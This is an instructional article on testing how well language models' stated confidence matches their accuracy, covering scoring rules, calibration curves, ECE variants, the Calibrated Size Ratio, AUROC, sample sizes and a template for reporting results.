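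They tested four models this way in February 2026, using SimpleQA without answer options: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but all four had negative average scores at 75% and 90%, so they would have scored better by never answering. A negative score at 90% means that fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right, which is direct evidence of overconfidence at that threshold. Some of this overconfidence may be due to how SimpleQA's writers filtered questions.

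A positive score is weaker evidence, particularly on easy items. A model that answered all 50 items in the running example and got 48 right would score $48 - 2 \times 9 = 30$ points at the 90% threshold, even if it never abstained on any question, however hard.

A single threshold also can't distinguish a model that is 91% sure from one that is 99% sure, since both should answer at 90%. Testing several thresholds gives more detail, and averaging over all of them leads back to the Brier score. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. With these points, a model that answers wrongly loses the $t$ it could have had by abstaining. A model that abstains when its answer would have been right loses $1-t$. If a model answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above $t$, its average loss over all thresholds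 from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^c t\,dt = \frac{c^2}{2} \quad\text{if wrong,}\qquad \int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-c)^2}{2} \quad\text{if right.}$$

The penalty averaged equally over all thresholds is exactly half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore measures how well a model's confidence would guide decisions if every threshold were equally important. A clinic that accepts only answers with confidence above 90% may learn more from the penalty at that threshold.

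Teachers have used simpler versions of these rules for decades. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares several of them on 31 language models. In one scheme, the model chooses a confidence level along with its answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points at the low, medium and high levels, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. Medium has the highest expected score when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and high has the highest above 80%. The models' ranking under this scheme was close to their ranking by accuracy. The ranking changed more when the models gave a probability for every option and the researchers applied the Brier score to the full distribution.

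### Extreme errors

The Brier and log scores both favour honest reports, but they treat errors near certainty very differently.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a model's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99.9%, its Brier score rises by less than a quarter, while its log score triples. The two scores also penalize small exaggerations differently. If a model reports 54% when the true chance is 50%, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.0016. It gets worse by the same amount if the model reports 99% when the true chance is 95%. The expected log score gets worse by about 13 times as much in the second case as in the first.

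Someone who worries mainly about confident errors might therefore prefer the log score. If a model reports 99% confidence when the true chance of being correct is 95%, the implied error rate is one in 100 when the actual rate is one in 20. That difference matters if nobody checks answers with confidence above 90%.

A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average log score infinite. This would happen often, because models often round their stated confidence to 100%. Testers can replace 100% with a slightly lower figure, but the result then depends on the figure they choose. In a 100-item test, one such error adds 0.046 to the average log score if the replacement is 99%, and 0.138 if it is 99.9999%. A mistake in the answer key has the same effect as a real error, so one wrong entry in the key can change a ranking.

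For most tests, the Brier score is the safer main result because no single item can add more than $1/n$ to it when the tester scores only the chosen answer. The tester can also report the log score, using a replacement value for 100% confidence chosen before the test, and list every wrong answer given at 99% confidence or above.

### Easy items

A proper scoring rule can't make up for a test with too few errors. Suppose the model in the 50-item example reported 80% confidence in each of the ten answers where its confidence was below 90%. Two other models gave the same 50 answers, but one reported 95% confidence in all of them and the other reported 100%. The last column shows the three models' scores on 50 harder items, of which each model gets 30 right. On these items, the first model lowers its confidence to 60%, while the other two keep theirs the same.

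| Reported confidence on the easy items | Easy items: 48 of 50 right | Easy items: 49 of 50 right | Harder items: 30 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 40 items, 80% on 10 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.240 |
| 95% on every item | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.363 |
| 100% on every item | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.400 |

With two errors on the easy items, the model that lowered its confidence scores best, but only by about 0.005. If one of those two answers had been right, it would have scored worst of the three. On the harder items, it leads by more than 0.12.

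The scores are so close on the easy items because confidence can improve them only slightly. At 96% accuracy, the uncertainty term is only 0.038, and resolution can't exceed that. *Check The Scoreboard* gives another reason to include harder items. The models it tested stated high confidence and rarely abstained on two easier question sets, but were more cautious on a set of graduate-level questions.

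The tester should therefore report the Brier score for each difficulty band, together with accuracy and the three terms of Murphy's formula. An average over all bands would depend on how many easy items the tester included.

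## Drawing and testing a calibration curve

A Brier score for each difficulty band shows how well the model did on those questions, but not at which confidence levels it was overconfident. A calibration curve shows this by comparing accuracy with confidence at each level. A useful curve requires many answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model produces a ragged one on a short test.

### Plotting accuracy against confidence

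Suppose a model answers 200 items, half from an easier band and half from a harder one, and always states 55%, 75%, 85% or 95% confidence. The tester draws the curve in five steps:

1. Group the answers by confidence.
2. Calculate the accuracy of each group.
3. Plot accuracy on the vertical axis against mean confidence on the horizontal axis, with a diagonal line where the two are equal.
4. Add an exact 95% interval to each point and print the number of answers beside it.
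5. Draw a separate curve for each difficulty band.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Exact 95% interval | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 46–88% | −15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 61–92% | −5 points |
| 85% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 66–90% | +5 points |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 76–91% | +10 points |

Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The lower end of each interval is the accuracy at which a model would get at least the observed number of answers right only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the accuracy at which it would get at most that number right only 2.5% of the time.

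The largest gap on the plot is at 55%, but that group has only 20 answers, and its interval easily includes 55%. Only the interval for the 95% group excludes the stated confidence. With many groups, an interval will occasionally exclude the stated confidence by chance, even if the model is calibrated. With ten groups, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 40%.

Answers given with complete certainty should have their own group, because a calibrated model would never get one wrong. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, grouped people's answers this way, with one group for 90–99% confidence and another for 100%.

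The separate curves change the picture considerably. The table splits the same 200 answers by band.

| Confidence | Easier items: right | Harder items: right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 of 5 | 9 of 15 |
| 75% | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| 85% | 28 of 30 | 12 of 20 |
| 95% | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The model is underconfident by 10 points on the easier items and overconfident by 18 points on the harder ones. All 15 of its confidently wrong answers are in the harder band, so a tester who used only the easier items would have found none.

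Baranski and Petrusic found the hard-easy effect in visual tasks too. In one task, ten graduate students compared the distances of two lines from a central marker, at four levels of difficulty. One distance was about 10% longer than the other in the easiest pairs and about 3% longer in the hardest.

Questions are worth separating by number of options as well as by difficulty. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a decision model, on 1,065 synthetic items. Its mean confidence was only 2.7 points above its accuracy, but it was overconfident by 22 points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on the much more numerous questions with three to five. Correcting all its probabilities with a single temperature made calibration worse, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Another language model wrote and labelled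 the items, so these figures describe agreement with that model's labels.

### Expected calibration error

ECE reduces the curve to one number. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ answers, mean confidence $c_g$ and accuracy $a_g$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,|c_g - a_g|.$$

For the 200 answers, this is

$$\frac{20 \times 15 + 30 \times 5 + 50 \times 5 + 100 \times 10}{200} = 8.5 \text{ points}.$$

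ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that was underconfident by 8.5 points in every group would have the same ECE as this one. The tester should therefore also report the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is 85.5% minus 81.5%, or +4 points. However, overconfidence in some groups can cancel out underconfidence in others when the signed gap is calculated.

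Errors can also partly cancel out in ECE. It is 10 points on the easier items and 19.5 on the harder ones, but only 8.5 on all the items together. The easier and harder items have opposite errors at the same confidence levels, and these offset each other before the formula removes the signs. Similarly, Laya's ECE was 7.3 points on all items together, but averaged 14.3 when Khan and Misri calculated it separately for four types of question.

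### What a calibrated model would score

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of zero in a finite test. If it gives 10 answers at 80%, it will sometimes get 7 right and sometimes 9, and either result counts as a 10-point gap. The average gap for $m$ answers, each with a probability $p$ of being right, is approximately

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

At 80% confidence, this gives about 10 points for 10 answers and 3 points for 100. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up across groups instead of canceling.

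A tester can allow for this by simulating a calibrated model on the same set of answers:

1. Keep every answer's confidence, but ignore whether the answer was right.
2. Mark each answer right at random, with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Calculate ECE with the same groups as before.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the simulated ECEs exceed.

For the 200 answers, a normal approximation gives an average simulated ECE of about 3.7 points and a 5% cut-off of about 6. The observed ECE of 8.5 is above the cut-off, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

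*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, recommends judging ECE against this kind of baseline. Khan and Misri used it with Laya and got the results below.

| Questions | Items | Signed gap | ECE | 5% cut-off for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five options | 681 | −5.4 points | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Twelve options | 270 | +22.5 points | 22.5 | 3.6 |
| Scores on a scale | 89 | +8.3 points | 13.7 | 13.8 |
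| Yes or no | 25 | −11.7 points | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The last column shows that a calibrated model could easily score 15.4 points on the yes-or-no questions, because there are only 25 of them. Without that column, they would seem to show a much worse problem than the questions with three to five options. The simulation assumes that the answers are independent, so the cut-off would be too low if some items were rewordings of one another.

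### Choosing the groups

When a model uses only a few confidence values, the tester can make each value its own group. Otherwise, two rules are common. *Equal-width* groups cover equal parts of the confidence scale, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. *Equal-count* groups each contain the same number of answers, so they are narrower where more of the answers fall.

Wide confidence groups can hide errors. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets them all right, then gives 50 at 100% and gets 45 right. If one group covers 90% to 100%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the measured gap is zero. Separate groups would show 10 points of underconfidence at 90% and 10 points of overconfidence at 100%.

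Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, apart from sampling noise, grouping predictions can make a model look much better calibrated than it is, but never worse. They tested an image classifier on 25,000 photographs. With 15 groups, its calibration error appeared to be about 2 points, but finer groups showed it was at least twice that.

Finer groups add more chance error in small samples because each group contains fewer answers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the usual grouped measures increase with the number of groups when the amount of data stays the same. For Laya, the average ECE over the four question types rose from 13.3 points with five equal-width groups to 15.6 with 20. ECEs from papers that use different grouping rules therefore aren't directly comparable.

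Equal-count groups seem to be the better default. In simulations for *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), they consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width groups. ECE-sweep was the best method tested, especially for small samples. It uses as many equal-count groups as it can without accuracy falling from one group to the next.

Another approach subtracts the expected chance error. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that works with squared gaps:

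$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\left[(c_g-a_g)^2 - \frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g-1}\right].$$

The second term in the bracket estimates how much of the squared gap comes from luck. For the 200 answers, this correction lowers the square root of the total from 9.1 points to 7.0. If the number of groups quadruples, the corrected estimator needs only about twice as many answers, while the uncorrected one needs about four times as many.

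A low corrected value doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a formal test of calibration, compared the test's results on image classifiers with the classifiers' corrected errors and found no clear relation between the two.

*Smoothed ECE*, introduced by Błasiok and Nakkiran in 2023, avoids fixed groups. It estimates accuracy at a confidence $t$ from all the answers, giving more weight to those with confidence close to $t$:

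$$\hat{\mu}(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)\, o_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t, c_i)}.$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight $K_\sigma$ follows a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) describes as specially reflected at the ends of the scale. The estimate then changes gradually as an answer's confidence changes, rather than jumping as it can when answers are sorted into groups.

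The tester still has to choose the width. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* fixed it at 0.05 to make the results comparable with those from groups 5 points wide. Ignoring sampling error, a smoothed ECE of 3 points at that width means that changing the model's confidences by at most about 8 points on average could make it calibrated.

In a smoothed plot, the thickness of the curve shows how many answers lie at each confidence level. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that such plots leave out how informative the confidences are, which can make it hard to compare two ways of correcting a model. Smoothing also adds little when a model uses only four or five confidence values.

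None of these methods makes up for a small sample. According to the 2025 review, even the two least biased estimators need at least 500 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 10 points, and 10,000 to detect one of 2 points. With 50 items, a tester would do better to report the table of groups and their intervals than to rely on any version of ECE.

### The Calibrated Size Ratio

ECE treats a 5-point gap the same way everywhere on the scale. At 55% confidence, such a gap means that the model is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%. At 95%, it means that the model is wrong twice as often as it claims. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) to give more weight to errors at high confidence:

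$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-c_i}.$$

A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 10 to the sum and one at 99% adds 100, because a calibrated model would make one error in every 10 or 100 such answers. A calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1, and a higher value suggests overconfidence. Its standard deviation for a calibrated model is approximately

$$\sigma_{\text{CSR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}.$$

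For the 200 answers, CSR is 2.02, so a calibrated model would need to give about twice as many answers to make errors like these. The standard deviation is 0.24, which puts the result more than four standard deviations above 1.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues convert this distance into a "risk probability", the probability that a calibrated model would score lower. The name is misleading because that isn't the probability that this model is overconfident.

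CSR was tested on simulated models with ten different patterns of confidence. Each combination of confidence pattern and accuracy was run 100 times, with 1,000 answers per run. When the models were calibrated, CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 in at most 1% of runs for any pattern. When true accuracy was half the stated confidence, CSR exceeded that threshold in at least 99% of runs for every pattern.

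The results were less consistent for milder overconfidence, in which answers given with 90% confidence were right 68% of the time and answers given with 99% confidence were right 90% of the time.

| Pattern of confidence | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Runs more than three standard deviations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 80% to 100% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Very strongly concentrated near 100% | 93% | 86% | 79% |
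| Concentrated near both 0% and 100% | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Concentrated near 100% | 86% | 69% | 26% |

In the last row, CSR usually missed overconfidence of 17 points. Each answer with confidence very close to 100% greatly increases the standard deviation, whether the answer is right or wrong, so even a high CSR may not stand out. The signed gap would have easily revealed the problem, because with these confidences and 1,000 answers, a calibrated model's accuracy would typically be within about 1 point of its mean confidence.

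This matters for language models, which often state confidences close to 100%. As with the log score, the tester has to cap confidences of exactly 100%, and the result can depend on the cap. On one set of phone motion data, a recalibrated classifier had an ECE of 0.4 points and a CSR above 31,000. CSR can therefore reveal a few extreme errors that ECE misses, but a CSR that isn't clearly above 1 is weak evidence against overconfidence.

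### How many confident answers to collect

A tester who cares mainly about confident errors can plan the test around one part of the curve. Suppose the question is whether answers given at 95% confidence are really right 95% of the time ($p_0$) or only 90% ($p_1$). For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the lower accuracy, the number of answers needed is roughly

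$$m = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 \approx 150.$$

In 150 such answers, a calibrated model would make 7 or 8 errors on average, and a model that is right 90% of the time would make 15. The exact version of the test would count 13 or more errors as overconfidence. It would then detect the second model's overconfidence about 75% of the time, so raising that to 80% takes somewhat more than 150 answers.

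| True accuracy of answers given at 95% | Approximate number of these answers needed |
|---|---|
| 93% | 820 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 85% | 44 |
| 80% | 22 |

These numbers count only the answers given at 95% confidence. To get 150 such answers from a band, the tester needs about 300 items if the model answers half of the band's items at 95%, and about 750 if it answers a fifth.

The 40 confident answers in the running example are nearly enough to detect an accuracy of 85%, but far too few to detect 90% reliably. If the model's accuracy in a harder band is much lower than its confidence, a smaller sample can be enough.

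### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence scores do not help identify its errors. If it gives 80% confidence on every item and gets 80% of them right, its signed gap and ECE are both zero, but a clinic that wanted to check the doubtful answers could not use the scores to find them.

Such a model lacks discrimination. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this. To calculate AUROC, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one, scores each pair 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and then averages the scores.

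Suppose a model gives right answers at 95%, 90% and 70%, and wrong answers at 90% and 60%. That makes six pairs:

| Right answer | Compared with wrong answer at 90% | Compared with wrong answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, so AUROC is 0.75, halfway between chance and perfect separation.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model had reported 30 points less for every answer, AUROC would still be 0.75, but calibration would be very different. Calibration and ranking can also change separately. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a 2026 audit of decision models, reports that in a study it cites on regional Indonesian languages, JEV's calibration error did not grow, but its confidence became worse at ranking its own errors.

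Baranski and Petrusic found a similar separation in people. Telling participants after each difficult judgement whether it was right improved their discrimination but not their calibration. Discrimination also fell as judgements got harder, which is a reason to report AUROC for each difficulty band.

Like the other measures, AUROC needs errors. In the 50-item example, if all ten less confident answers were at 80%, AUROC would be 0.92, but that high score would depend on just two wrong answers. If one of them had swapped confidence levels with a right answer at 95%, AUROC would have been 0.66.

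Weak discrimination was common in older models. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 four-option questions from medical licensing exams. Each question was given in three wordings, and the models gave a probability for every option.

According to the abstract, mean confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 points between right and wrong answers. In the detailed results, however, the largest difference was 5.9 points, for Llama 3 70B, and four models were more confident on average when they were wrong.

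| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

GPT-4o was underconfident by about 11 points overall, so it would have had few confidently wrong answers at a high threshold. But its confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was about 0.60, assuming the published standard deviations describe individual answers and the confidences are roughly normally distributed.

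However, a difference between mean confidences is only a rough measure of discrimination. If a model gave every right answer 90% confidence and every wrong answer 88%, the difference would be just 2 points, but AUROC would be a perfect 1.

Newer models may do better. In the 2026 medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, high-confidence answers made up a much smaller share of GPT-5's errors than of GPT-4o's, but comparing errors alone can't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues found more direct evidence in the high AUROCs of two recent models, though these are based on trivia questions and very few errors.

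### A template for reporting results

A report should first describe how the tester produced the numbers:

- the model version, date, settings and full prompt
- the source of the items, how the tester sampled them and set the difficulty bands, and how many share a source
- the checks on the answer key, and the number of errors they found
- the number of abstentions, unreadable replies and other exclusions in each band
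- the confidence threshold and the rule for grouping answers, with a statement that the tester fixed both in advance.

The results can then go in one table, next to the calibration curves. This table shows the results for the invented test of 200 items.

| Result | Easier items | Harder items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items scored | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 34 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 66% | 81.5% |
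| Mean confidence | 87% | 84% | 85.5% |
| Signed gap | −10 points | +18 points | +4 points |
| ECE | 10 points | 19.5 points | 8.5 points |
| 5% cut-off for a calibrated model's ECE | about 9 | about 9 | about 6 |
| Brier score for the chosen answer | 0.047 | 0.268 | 0.157 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Answers at 90% confidence or above | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Confidently wrong answers | 0 | 15 | 15 |
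| Error rate among confident answers, with exact 95% interval | 0% (0–7%) | 30% (18–45%) | 15% (9–24%) |

The last column depends on the mix of items, so a summary that quotes only one column should use the harder band and name it. The tester should also publish the confidence, chosen option and keyed answer for every item, so that readers can apply other thresholds and groupings. If the items must stay private, numbered rows without the question text are enough.
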